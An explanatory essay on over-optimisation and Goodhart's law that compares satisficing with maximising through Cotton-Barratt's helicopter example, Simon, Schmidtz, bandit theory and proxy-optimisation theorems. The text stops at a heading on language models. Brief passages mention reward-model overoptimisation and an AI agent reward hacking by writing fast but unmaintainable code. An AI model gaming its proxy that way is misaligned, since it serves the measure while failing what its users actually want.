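# Does the warning against over-optimising apply to a system that already meets its goal with margin?

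## The warning, and what it means to meet a goal with margin

Over-optimisation means improving something by a chosen measure past the point where the improvement serves its purpose. The idea appears in economics, engineering and artificial intelligence research. In AI, for example, training can raise a model's score while the behaviour its designers care about gets worse. The usual examples involve someone who has not yet reached their goal, but many systems already exceed theirs. A bridge may be able to carry several times the load it will ever carry, and a program may respond so quickly that nobody notices a delay. Whether the warning still applies to such systems depends on why over-optimisation does damage.

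### Alice, Bob and the helicopter

*Don't Over-Optimize Things*, an essay that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt posted on the discussion sites Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in June 2022, gives a short, clear account of the damage. It takes the dictionary sense of optimising, making something as good as possible, and splits it into two stages. The first is working out what the thing is for, and so what counts as good. The second is searching for the option that does best by that standard. Both stages are part of optimising in the full sense, but only the second feels like it. Cotton-Barratt uses "over-optimization" to mean doing too much of the second stage for a given purpose.

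In his example, which he admits is exaggerated, a busy executive called Alice has to get from one important meeting to another in a nearby city, and she is certain to be late for the second. She hands the problem to her assistant, Bob, who asks what he should optimise for. She tells him to get her there as fast as possible, imagining that he will work out whether a taxi or a train is quicker.

A taxi takes about 90 minutes. The train takes about 60, plus 10 minutes of travel at each end and a 20-minute wait, so 100 in all. The taxi is faster, and a less eager assistant would book it, but Bob keeps looking. The trip is too short for a private jet, but a helicopter would take 65 minutes, with 15 to reach the helipad, 45 in the air and 5 for getting in and out. Then he realises that, with the right phone calls, he can find a taxi driver who will break the speed limit and do the whole trip in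 60. A similar driver on the way to the helipad would cut the helicopter trip to 57. Having the helicopter pick Alice up from the nearest open ground, with or without permission to land there, would bring it below 55. Bob eventually returns to the private jet, with a cleared street as the runway and a skydiving instructor to bring Alice down on the hotel roof.

Bob is wasting time, but Cotton-Barratt's stronger complaint is that his solutions get worse as he keeps searching. Bob doesn't fully understand what Alice wants, and each round of search finds options that look better to him but conflict with what she wants. Alice never mentioned money, the law or her own safety, because they don't affect the choice between a taxi and a train.

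Something else goes missing along the way. Bob thought of the taxi and the train first because they are common, and they are common because they are often good choices. His first ideas therefore carry knowledge that he never had to spell out, and a long search discards it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that form part of the world they act in, describes the same danger in general terms: typical options tend to stay inside the range where a measure can be trusted, and optimising too hard leads out of that range. (One reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay saw a cousin of the problem in control engineering, where a more responsive controller is also a less stable one.)

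Cotton-Barratt offers two remedies. Bob could reflect more on the purpose, perhaps by going back to Alice, who would tell him that the budget starts to matter when it runs into thousands of dollars and that she does not want legal or physical risk. Or, instead of purely optimising, he could take the first pretty good option and stop, or collect a few and choose the one that feels best. Cotton-Barratt credits the general idea behind this second remedy to Jan Kulveit, who put it as "argmax → softmax". Argmax always picks the top-scoring option, while softmax picks at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be picked.

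He does not claim to know which remedy works better, since that depends on where Bob's unspoken knowledge lies. If Bob can sense that street runways are a bad idea, choosing among several options by gut feeling will help. If the knowledge lies mostly in the order in which options occur to him, he does better to stop early. Cotton-Barratt still leans towards reflection, since it takes little except time, and he thinks it is often worth spending 3–30% of an activity's time on it. A footnote gives a toy calculation, which assumes that every doubling of the time spent reflecting makes the work 10% better. If x is the share of time spent reflecting, quality grows as x to the power 0.1375 (the base-2 logarithm of 1.1), and the share left for the work itself is 1 − x. The product of the two is largest at x = 0.1375/1.1375, or about 12%, the figure he gives. Since some misunderstanding will survive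 any amount of reflection, he expects a combination of both remedies to be best in many cases. He also allows that heavy optimisation is sometimes right, for instance in a chess final, where it is clear what counts as winning.

### The same journey with time to spare

In the story, Alice will be late whatever Bob does, so every minute he saves is worth something to her, and the helicopter's 25-minute advantage over the taxi is a real benefit to set against the expense. Bob never reaches a point where he has done enough, which matters a good deal when applying the story to systems that already perform well enough. The advice to take a "pretty good" option is also slightly odd here, because every option falls short to some degree by the only standard Alice mentioned.

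Suppose instead that her second meeting starts in three hours. Bob has the same options and the same instruction. The taxi still takes 90 minutes, and Alice now arrives with 90 minutes to spare.

| Option | Travel time | Time to spare | What Alice did not ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 100 min | 80 min | A wait for the right train |
| Taxi | 90 min | 90 min | Nothing unusual |
| Helicopter from a helipad | 65 min | 115 min | A large bill |
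| Car with a speeding driver | 60 min | 120 min | Legal and physical risk |
| Speeding car, then helicopter | 57 min | 123 min | The bill and the risk |
| Helicopter from the nearest open ground | Under 55 min | Over 125 min | All of that, and perhaps an angry landowner |

The *goal* is what Alice actually wants, whether or not anyone can measure it: to get to the meeting on time, unhurt, at a reasonable price and without breaking the law. The *proxy* is travel time, the measurable stand-in that Bob works on. The *requirement*, or target, is the level that counts as good enough, here a journey of no more than 180 minutes. The *margin* is the amount by which an option beats the requirement. The 90 minutes are a *measured margin* because they come from the proxy. The *true margin* is the surplus in the goal itself, which a timetable can't show.

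*Satisficing* means accepting an option because it meets the requirement, without looking for the best one. *Maximising* means choosing the option with the highest score. A satisficing Bob books whichever of the taxi and the train he checks first, since both get Alice there in time, even though the train is 10 minutes slower. A maximising Bob rejects the train because it is slower, then looks for a helicopter. The two differ in *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. One rough measure is the number of options the process compares. Bob has compared two when he finds the taxi, and about eight when he starts clearing the street.

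Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put most of this into symbols. The decision-maker's true goal assigns each state s of a system a value G(s), but the decision-maker cannot act on G and has to use a proxy, M(s). They study a rule that permits every state for which M(s) is at least some threshold c. In their setting, raising c increases the pressure, because it leaves fewer and more extreme states. A satisficer fixes c at the requirement and takes any state that passes, while a maximiser in effect keeps raising c until only the top-scoring state is left. In the example, let M be Alice's minutes to spare, so that higher numbers are better. At c = 0 all six rows of the table pass, including the absurd ones, and at c = 124 only the last one does. A low threshold therefore helps because it keeps the good options, which Bob happens to think of first, even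 though it also keeps the bad ones.

When pressure of this kind breaks the link between M and G, the result is an instance of *Goodhart's law*. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant describe over-optimisation as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Either outcome is a problem for someone who still needs more of the goal, but someone who already has enough has to worry only about harm.

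Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, draw the line more exactly. They ask what happens to the expected value of the goal among options whose proxy score exceeds m, as m rises towards its limit, and they distinguish four outcomes:

- With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal climbs to its maximum.
- In the benign case the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero, yet the goal still climbs to its maximum.
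- In the weak case the expected goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum.
- In the strong case the goal sinks to its minimum.

The benign case usefully corrects the popular wording, since a measure can stop being informative at the top end while pursuing it still does good. The categories don't include requirements, but adding one changes how much each outcome matters. If the goal levels off above the requirement, further optimisation wastes only effort. In the strong case, the expected goal eventually falls below any requirement set above its minimum, however large the initial margin.

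Alice's three-hour version looks like the harmful kind. From the taxi row down, the measured margin grows by more than 35 minutes, but she gains only extra protection against delay, and a taxi could already take twice as long as expected and still get her there for the start. The bill and the danger are the same as in the original story, without the benefit that might have justified them. Once a taxi will do, Alice also loses almost nothing when Bob spends time reflecting instead of searching for something faster, whereas Cotton-Barratt's 12% came from a calculation in which every minute of reflection is a minute lost to productive work.

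### Why this is not premature optimisation

Cotton-Barratt quotes in passing the programmers' proverb that "premature optimization is the root of all evil" to support reflecting first. The proverb is easy to confuse with his own warning. It is best known from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who used it twice in 1974, but its origin is unclear. Gerwitz (2004), in *Premature optimization is the root of all evil*, reports that Knuth later credited it to Tony Hoare, and that Hoare, when asked, did not remember it and suggested it came from Edsger Dijkstra or folklore.

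Knuth (1974) complained in his Turing Award lecture, *Computer Programming as an Art*, that programmers worried about efficiency "in the wrong places and at the wrong times". He discussed this at greater length in a paper on structured programming from the same year. In a passage reprinted in MathWorks' *Knuth on go to* (2009), he wrote that programmers should forget about small efficiencies about 97% of the time but should not pass up their chances in the critical 3%. He based that figure on the observation, quoted from the same paper in the reading notes *Premature optimisation* (2019), that about 3% of the source text accounts for most of the running time in programs that do not spend their time waiting for input and output. Speeding up that code by 10% makes the whole program almost 10% faster, while doubling the speed of a routine that takes 1% of the running time saves half a percent.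 Knuth wanted programmers to measure first because they guess badly at which parts are critical.

So his advice is about when and where to optimise. Once the measurements are in, he favours optimising hard, and he thought an easily obtained 12% improvement well worth having in a quality program. His argument doesn't depend on the program already being fast enough. Bob would make the equivalent mistake if he planned the quickest walk from Alice's office to the taxi rank before comparing the taxi with the train. In Cotton-Barratt's example, Bob instead works on the right quantity without knowing what else matters, and better timing would not fix that.

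Knuth's warning and Cotton-Barratt's overlap when speed is a proxy for code quality. Knuth thought that misplaced efficiency wasted time and also left behind complicated code that was hard to debug and maintain. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on AI systems that game their tasks, uses nearly the same case, though only as an illustration of Goodhart's law. Under normal effort, an instruction to make code fast goes along with good engineering, but an AI agent that optimises hard for speed produces code that is fast and unmaintainable. Knuth saw the problem with proxies too, remarking in the structured programming paper that people like to set themselves an easily understood quantitative goal, such as abolishing the "go to" instruction, when they want good program structure.

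### Four questions in one

Asking whether Bob should stop at the taxi runs together several questions that can have different answers.

Whether more search is wasted depends on what an earlier arrival is worth to Alice and how long the search takes. A faster route has little value if she would only sit in the hotel lobby, but she might instead use the time to prepare, and Bob might find the route in ten seconds.

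Whether more search is wasteful is a separate question from whether it does harm. Bob could spend an hour pricing helicopters and then book the taxi, which would waste the hour but leave Alice no worse off. In the original story, the helicopter saves Alice 25 minutes that she badly needs, so the search is not wasted, but its later results may still be terrible.

The 90-minute margin is real only if the taxi takes no longer than Bob thinks and being in the building on time is all she needs to do. If the road is closed, or the other side expects her an hour early to go through the papers, some or all of the surplus disappears.

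Alice knows when her meeting starts, but her instruction doesn't include the time. A human assistant would probably check her diary and book the taxi. A procedure that scores options by travel time alone cannot take the three hours into account, so it will not stop at the taxi. It will rank the speeding driver higher whether she is late or early.

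## Whether further search is wasted once an option is good enough

Bob might stop at the taxi because it gets Alice to her meeting on time and she needs nothing better. He might also stop because a faster route would not be worth enough to her to justify another half-hour of phone calls. Both reasons lead him to book the taxi here, but they can lead to different choices in other cases. The 90-minute margin is enough to justify stopping only if Bob is asking whether the taxi is good enough.

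### Stopping at good enough

The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of people who choose this way in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option is best. Simon found no evidence that people do such calculations in choices of any complexity. In his simplified model, an outcome has a payoff of 1 if it meets the chooser's aspiration level, Simon's term for the requirement, and 0 if it doesn't. People often look at options one at a time, and in the model they take the first satisfactory one. Simon introduced the word "satisficing", which combines "satisfy" and "suffice", a year later in a paper that used a model of foraging, as Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard recount in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*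 (2015).

Stopping at a good enough option can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight for each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, and then checking the opponent's replies, he got this down to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. A player who finds a forced checkmate generally doesn't look for another, and loses nothing by stopping, since every checkmate counts as the same win.

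Selling a house is less simple, because more money is better. Simon considered the objection that a seller may be very satisfied with either $16,000 or $25,000 but would surely prefer $25,000. He answered that the seller may not have both offers at once, and may have to accept or refuse each one before the next arrives. He added that if each extra dollar matters less as the price rises, scoring offers as 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory) may be a fair approximation to what the seller cares about. In his model, the aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who keeps beating his target will probably raise it, which would shrink the margin.

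Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing and optimising as different stopping rules. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimiser continues to the end of the line or until time runs out. A subtler optimiser may also stop early, but only if she thinks looking further isn't worth the time and effort. She may well choose the same meal as the satisficer, but she needs different information. The satisficer has to know what counts as adequate, while the subtler optimiser has to estimate how likely she is to find something better, how much better it would be and how much time and effort the search would take.

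### What one more look is worth

In a footnote, Schmidtz says that the subtle optimiser stops searching when the probability of finding a better option, multiplied by the utility of finding it, is less than the utility lost by searching further. For the comparison to work, the utility of finding a better option has to mean the gain over the best option so far.

Suppose that offers are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, that earlier offers stay open, and that each look subtracts 2 from the final value. If the best offer so far is x, the next one beats it with probability (100 − x)/100, by an average of (100 − x)/2. The expected improvement is the product of these, (100 − x)²/200. This equals 2 when (100 − x)² = 400, which means x = 80. Another look therefore raises the expected final value only if x is below 80.

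If the searcher also requires an offer of at least 60, an offer of 75 passes with a margin of 15. The next offer still has a 25% chance of beating it, by 12.5 on average, so one more look has an expected gain of 3.125. A look costs 2, so it is worth continuing. After an offer of 85, there is a 15% chance of gaining 7.5 on average, and the expected gain of 1.125 is less than the cost. Both offers meet the requirement with margin, but further search is wasted only after the offer of 85.

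The same assumptions show what happens, on average, to someone who takes the first offer at or above a fixed level:

| Lowest offer accepted | Number of looks | Offer accepted | Cost of looking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 40 | 57.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

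A satisficer who stops at 60 loses 5 points compared with the best rule, as does someone who insists on 90. Aiming too high is the more dangerous error, because taking the very first offer still nets 48, whereas the loss from holding out for something close to perfect has no limit.

The figure of 80 depends on the cost of looking. If each look costs 8, the stopping value falls to 60, so any offer that meets the requirement ends the search. If each look costs 0.5, it rises to 90. Switching to a better option can also be expensive. Schmidtz points out that someone who moved house every month would keep paying to move without ever enjoying the better house.

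Whether a margin of 15 is enough to stop searching depends just as much on what the surplus is worth. In the calculation, a point above 60 is worth the same as a point below it, which may be reasonable for money but less so for Alice's spare time. If each point above 60 is worth only half as much, the stopping value drops to about 72, and an offer of 75 is enough. If each is worth a quarter as much, the stopping value drops to 60. If points above 60 are worth nothing, as in Simon's model, paying for another look after meeting the requirement wastes money.

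### When nobody knows the odds

The searcher needs to know how offers are distributed to work out the stopping value of 80. Simon solved a similar problem in an appendix, for a seller who sets a new acceptance price each day. The best price for any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing well afterwards. If the seller is certain to sell by some final date, he can calculate the prices by working backwards from that date.

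Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, spread evenly between 0 and 100. Waiting costs him nothing, but he can't return to an earlier offer. He expects 50 on the last day, so the day before he should refuse anything lower. The lowest offer he should accept is 62.5 with two days still to come, and about 69.5 with three. He should therefore refuse an offer of 65 with three days to come but accept it with two, although the offer exceeds a requirement of 60 by 5 points in both cases.

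Simon argued that this takes virtually complete information about future offers. A real seller starts with a high price, watches what comes in and adjusts, without calculating any probabilities. Schmidtz makes a similar point about an optimiser choosing toothpaste. She could try to find the exact moment when comparing brands stops being worthwhile, but she would need information for that too, and collecting it could leave her worse off than buying a slightly worse toothpaste. Schmidtz accepts that she might settle for knowing roughly when to stop, and points out that she would then be satisficing about that decision.

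Schmidtz suspects that people have more reason to satisfice when they know exactly what they want, and more reason to optimise when they know their alternatives well. Jay Rosenberg told him about once listing the features he wanted in a house and deciding to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house Rosenberg looked at had 85%, so he bought it, and he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote.

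An easy success can also suggest that the alternatives are better than the searcher assumed. Someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may stop as planned, or may decide that the plan was too pessimistic about the market and resume with a higher target. Schmidtz allows for either response. In the numerical example, an offer of 85 ends the search if offers run from 0 to 100. If they run from 0 to 200, the same calculation gives a stopping value of about 172, so 85 is a poor offer. A surprisingly large margin can therefore be a reason to look further. However, Schmidtz warns that people who let their standards rise with their expectations can lose the ability to appreciate how well things are going.

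### Choosing repeatedly among unknown payoffs

An owner sells a particular house once, but many systems choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they have to learn. Researchers call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine with a single lever. Each arm pays out at random around an average that the player doesn't know. Trying an unfamiliar arm gives the player information, but it uses a turn that could have gone to the arm that looks best so far.

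The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected total shortfall from always choosing the best arm. Reverdy and colleagues cite a theorem by Lai and Robbins that any policy that solves the standard problem must pick each inferior arm a number of times that grows at least as fast as log T, where T is the number of rounds. If payoffs follow a bell curve with variance σ² for every arm, and an arm's average falls short of the best by Δ, the main term of this minimum is (2σ²/Δ²) log T. With σ and Δ both equal to 1, this comes to about 14 picks in a thousand rounds and 28 in a million. Regret therefore keeps growing, though slowly. A few unlucky payoffs can make the best arm look inferior, and a player who stopped trying it would never discover the mistake.

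For a satisficing player, Reverdy and colleagues measure regret from a threshold M instead. An arm with an average payoff of m has a regret of M − m if m is below M and zero otherwise, even if the best arm pays far more. They assume that at least one arm reaches M, since otherwise the player can never be satisfied. They also consider players who accept a chosen level of confidence rather than certainty. A related problem is to find, with a given probability, an arm within ε of the best. This takes a finite number of trials, but the number grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerated gap roughly quadruples it.

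Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a simple rule for choosing between arms that pay either 1 or 0. The player subtracts the target from each arm's average payoff so far, multiplies the result by the number of tries, and chooses the arm with the highest score. This makes the player explore when every arm falls short of the target, and become cautious once arms exceed it. With a target of 0.3, an arm that has averaged 0.4 over seven tries scores 0.7, while an arm that has averaged 0.6 over two tries scores 0.6, so the player chooses the first arm for its longer record despite its smaller margin. With a target of 0.7, the same arms score −2.1 and −0.2, so the player chooses the one with fewer tries.

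The paper proves that if at least one arm's true average exceeds the target, the player will, with probability 1, eventually choose only satisfactory arms. Regret against the target then stops growing. This happens because each use of a satisfactory arm adds to the evidence that it is good enough, but to establish that it is the best, the player would have to keep trying the others.

A player who settles for a good enough arm can still build up large regret against the best arm. Suppose that two arms average 0.8 and 0.7 and the target is 0.6. A player who settles on the second arm has no regret against the target, but loses 0.1 a round compared with the best arm, or 100 over a thousand rounds. This loss grows linearly, so in the long run it is much larger than the logarithmic regret of a good optimiser. Whether it matters depends on what the surplus above 0.6 is worth.

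Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also argue that regret against the best arm stays finite if the target lies halfway between the two highest averages. Only the best arm then meets the target, so satisficing and optimising favour the same arm. But the player needs to know something about the payoffs to set such a target. They acknowledge that approximations in their proof could make the calculated bound inaccurate, although their simulations support it. Both results also assume that the payoff probabilities never change. If another arm improves after the player has settled, the player may never notice.

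### Whether taking less than the best can be rational

In all these cases the satisficer saves effort or lacks information. Michael Slote makes a stronger claim in his 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*, which Schmidtz quotes at length. He argues that a person can rationally take less than the best even when only his own good is at stake and he would lose nothing by holding out. His example is a house seller who wants a good price but isn't seeking the best one. The seller accepts a satisfactory offer at once, although he could wait a few days without loss or risk. He isn't anxious about the sale, only modest in what he wants. Slote thinks this isn't irrational by common-sense standards.

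Schmidtz doubts that common sense supports this conclusion. In a real housing market, turning down a satisfactory offer is risky, and he thinks our sympathy for the seller reflects that risk. Slote can't remove the risk from the example and still rely on the intuition.

Schmidtz also offers a case that involves no search. A seller receives two offers at the same time, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so the seller can't justify taking the smaller one by saying it is satisfactory. Whatever makes the larger offer better is also a reason to take it, as Philip Pettit argued in 1984. Schmidtz adds the premise that a choice is rational only if the chooser doesn't recognise clearly better reasons for an alternative. It follows that knowingly taking $200,000 is irrational.

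Slote would deny that the choice needs a reason. A rational woman might grab a blouse from her wardrobe without being able to explain why she took that one rather than a similar one. Schmidtz agrees about the blouse, because if she is late for a train she has a good reason not to spend time choosing. But that is a reason not to compare the blouses, and it doesn't apply to the house seller, who has already compared the offers. Schmidtz allows that someone who values moderation for its own sake could choose the more modest option for that reason, but the modest option is then arguably the better one for that person.

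Much of the dispute depends on whether "the best" refers to one part of life or to life as a whole. Schmidtz calls seeking the first local optimising and seeking the second global optimising. Looking for the perfect house takes time away from children, work or health, so a person who wants the best life overall will often satisfice about houses. Slote (2009), in *Two Views of Satisficing*, attributes a view of this kind to many economists and philosophers, who think that seeking less than the best makes sense only in certain cases, such as when maximising is impossible or when settling for less in one area is a means to doing best overall.

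A Metapsychology review of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection edited by Michael Byron, groups him with Schmidtz, James Dreier and Jan Narveson as philosophers who deny that satisficing is rational in itself. Byron's *Satisficing and optimality* (1998) begins with the common idea, which he allows may be wrong, that practical reason is strictly instrumental. If reason is largely a matter of finding suitable means to our ends, then choosing a worse means when a better one is available needs an explanation, such as a benefit elsewhere.

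Slote's best example against this view is a woman who wants to be a fine lawyer like her mother, but does not want to be as good a lawyer as she can be. Her limited ambition need not come from a fear of neglecting the rest of her life. Schmidtz agrees that her aim can be rational, but looks for how it benefits her. For instance, her mother's standard may be more concrete and realistic than "the best possible", and it may be a step towards something higher. Slote can reply that she might have none of this in mind. Schmidtz would then say that we have an intuition that her aim makes sense, but have not yet explained why it does.

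The same dispute arises in ethics. Maximising consequentialism requires people to do whatever has the best outcome, and many find that too demanding. John Turri, in *Satisficing*, notes that by common sense, giving away 50% is better than giving away 5% but isn't required. Satisficing consequentialism requires only an outcome that is good enough. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version of this theory permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose the outcome will be worth 100 if Mary does nothing, she can reduce it to 90 without gaining or losing anything herself, and 80 is good enough. A simple version of the theory permits her to reduce it, because 90 is still above 80.

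Some satisficers reply that people may settle for less only when doing better would involve a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that the theory fails even with this restriction. In *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, Turri answers a related objection from Tim Mulgan. He says that his own principle gives only a necessary condition for an outcome to be good enough. An act can meet that condition and still be wrong, so Mulgan's case doesn't refute the principle. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the theory without a full account of when someone has done enough. Under another proposal, people decide how much effort they are willing to give, within reason, and then have to do as much good as they can with it.

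Neither the appeal to sacrifice nor the limit on effort justifies turning down a free improvement, and the critics of satisficing seem to be right about that case. If Bob knew of two taxis that were equally cheap, safe and reliable, Alice's 90-minute margin would give him no reason to book the slower one. It would be different if the faster taxi only appeared to be better, but then the improvement wouldn't be free.

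### When there is no best option

The optimiser's rule can also fail. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock in which an immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine improves so steadily that he would always do better to wait one more day before drinking it. If he keeps waiting as long as another day is worth it, he never drinks the wine.

No day is best, so he has to pick one more or less arbitrarily. He might give himself until the end of the year and choose New Year's Eve. He can't justify choosing it over New Year's Day, but Schmidtz considers the choice rational because picking some day is better than waiting forever. A satisficer would have less trouble, since he could decide in advance how good the wine had to be and open the bottle when it was that good.

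## How pushing a proxy past the target can undo the goal

Bob can't tell from travel times alone whether a faster route has downsides. They are easy to spot when a private jet lands on a city street, but they can be much harder to see in other cases. Researchers have tried to work out when, in general, raising a proxy starts to harm the goal, and how much of a margin can be lost before anyone stops optimising.

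### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four effects. In the *regressional* effect, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so options with very high scores tend to be lucky as well as good. In the *extremal* effect, heavy selection leads to unusual options, for which the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* effect, the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, so raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. In the *adversarial* effect, an agent with its own aims manipulates the proxy.

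Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate the extremal and causal effects with the length of a language model's answers. The extremal effect occurs if longer answers were always better in the training data and the scoring model keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The causal effect occurs if informative answers tend to be both longer and better, and selecting for length produces long answers that are no more informative.

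Some of these effects are less dangerous than others to a system that already has a margin. If the noise is independent of the goal and both follow a bell curve, each extra point on the proxy raises the expected goal by a fixed fraction of a point, or half a point if the goal and the noise have equal variance. This noise makes the measured margin too optimistic, but more selection doesn't reduce the true margin. The causal effect may only waste effort, unless raising the proxy uses up something that matters. The extremal and adversarial effects can make the goal itself fall.

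### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

An incomplete proxy can also do harm, even when it contains no noise and nobody cheats. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who gives a robot a proxy to optimise. The state of the world is a list of features, and the human wants more of each, but the proxy covers only some of them. Every feature has a lowest possible value, and having more of any feature takes up limited resources. The robot can change the world in any way those resources allow, as long as it eventually raises the proxy as far as it will go.

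Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it a little would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using them on a measured feature would then raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of these four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is highest with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their plot, as the system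 optimises the proxy, the goal rises, levels off and then falls. They find an eventual loss whichever two features they put in the proxy.

### First the slack, then the margin

*Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a philosophy paper by Sven Neth, gives a smaller example. The world has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The goal is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the available resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. Since beauty is hard to measure, the proxy counts only x. The best achievable state has x and y each at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

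Suppose the world starts with x and y both at 3, and a total of 5 is good enough. The starting state uses 8 + 8 = 16 units of resources and leaves 4 unused. These unused resources are *slack*. While they last, one feature can be raised without lowering another. The table shows what happens if an optimiser raises x, lowering y only when it has to.

| x (the proxy) | y | Total (the goal) | Margin over 5 | Slack |
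|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 3.8 | 2.60 | 6.40 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.19 | 0.81 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

Until x reaches 3.58, further optimisation increases the margin. After that, every increase in x reduces y, and by a growing amount. At first, y falls by 1.5 times the increase in x. The ratio rises to 4 at x = 4 and to 19 at the end, so most of the damage comes late. The total is back at its starting value at x = 4 and meets the requirement until x reaches about 4.19, but the final increase of 0.06 in x lowers the total by another 0.75.

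A system can exceed its requirement by a large margin and still have no unused resources. If the world starts in the best state, with 3.32 of each feature, the margin is 1.64 but all the resources are already in use. Raising x then lowers the total immediately, though slowly at first. Whether it is safe to continue depends on what the next improvement will use up, as well as on the size of the margin.

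How long x can rise without harm also depends on the route the optimiser takes. The theorem fixes only the final state, so an optimiser could let beauty (y) decline while it still has spare resources. A procedure that always takes the most direct route to a higher x would leave y alone until resources ran out, but a less direct one might reduce y sooner.

### Whether the omitted features matter enough

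Driving an omitted feature to its minimum isn't always bad. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of y adds twice as much to the goal as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the limit, so the goal is highest when x is as low as possible. Optimising the proxy therefore also maximises the goal, and the theorem needs a further condition to show that anything goes wrong.

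Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of the goal, the set of states that reach that level and satisfy the resource constraint is compact, ignoring the lower limits on the features. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either takes the goal below that level or runs out of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the goal below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. That level could be a requirement, so if both the condition and the proviso hold, unlimited optimisation will eventually use up any margin.

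Neth objects that much depends on the proviso. In the first example, if x and y both start at 2, the total is 4. Fully optimising x raises it to 4.25, so the world ends up slightly better than it began, even though Compactness holds. Beauty can't fall below zero, and that limit prevents the larger loss.

Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. If the goal can't fall below some floor, every state is at or above it. The set therefore contains every state that satisfies the resource constraint, and without the lower limits it is unbounded. Yet a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The states keep their order, and optimising x leads to the same poor corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

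Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that is best for the goal has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. The theorem then implies that fully optimising the proxy misses the best state. Neth compares this to bargaining over a fixed budget, where the best deal would give something to at least one person who has no representative. But missing the best state matters little to someone who only needs a state that is good enough.

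*Actual Balance* is a condition under which fully optimising the proxy leaves things worse than doing nothing. It holds if some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. For example, a university department that counts publications might gain for a while by publishing more papers of slightly less significance. But if its papers already have some significance, no number of insignificant ones may be enough to make up for losing it.

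In the example with x and y, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a total above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). Neth's condition compares the final state with the start, but it is easy to adapt by comparing the final state with a requirement instead. From (3, 3), full optimisation lowers the goal's value from 6 to 4.25. This fails a requirement of 5 but meets a requirement of 4, though the margin falls from 2 to 0.25.

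Neth also measures the loss from optimising a proxy. In this example, full optimisation of x ends 2.40 below the best state, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.40 to find the true goal and pursue that instead. But a person at (3, 3) can also stop and keep 6, and compared with stopping, pursuing the true goal gains at most 0.64. A good starting position therefore weakens the case for putting a lot of effort into measuring the true goal, as well as the case for continuing with the proxy.

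All of these results describe the end state of the process. As Neth points out, they don't establish how quickly the process reaches it. A real optimiser might stop long before it uses up the slack, or it might pass the danger point very early.

### How the goal rises and falls in language models

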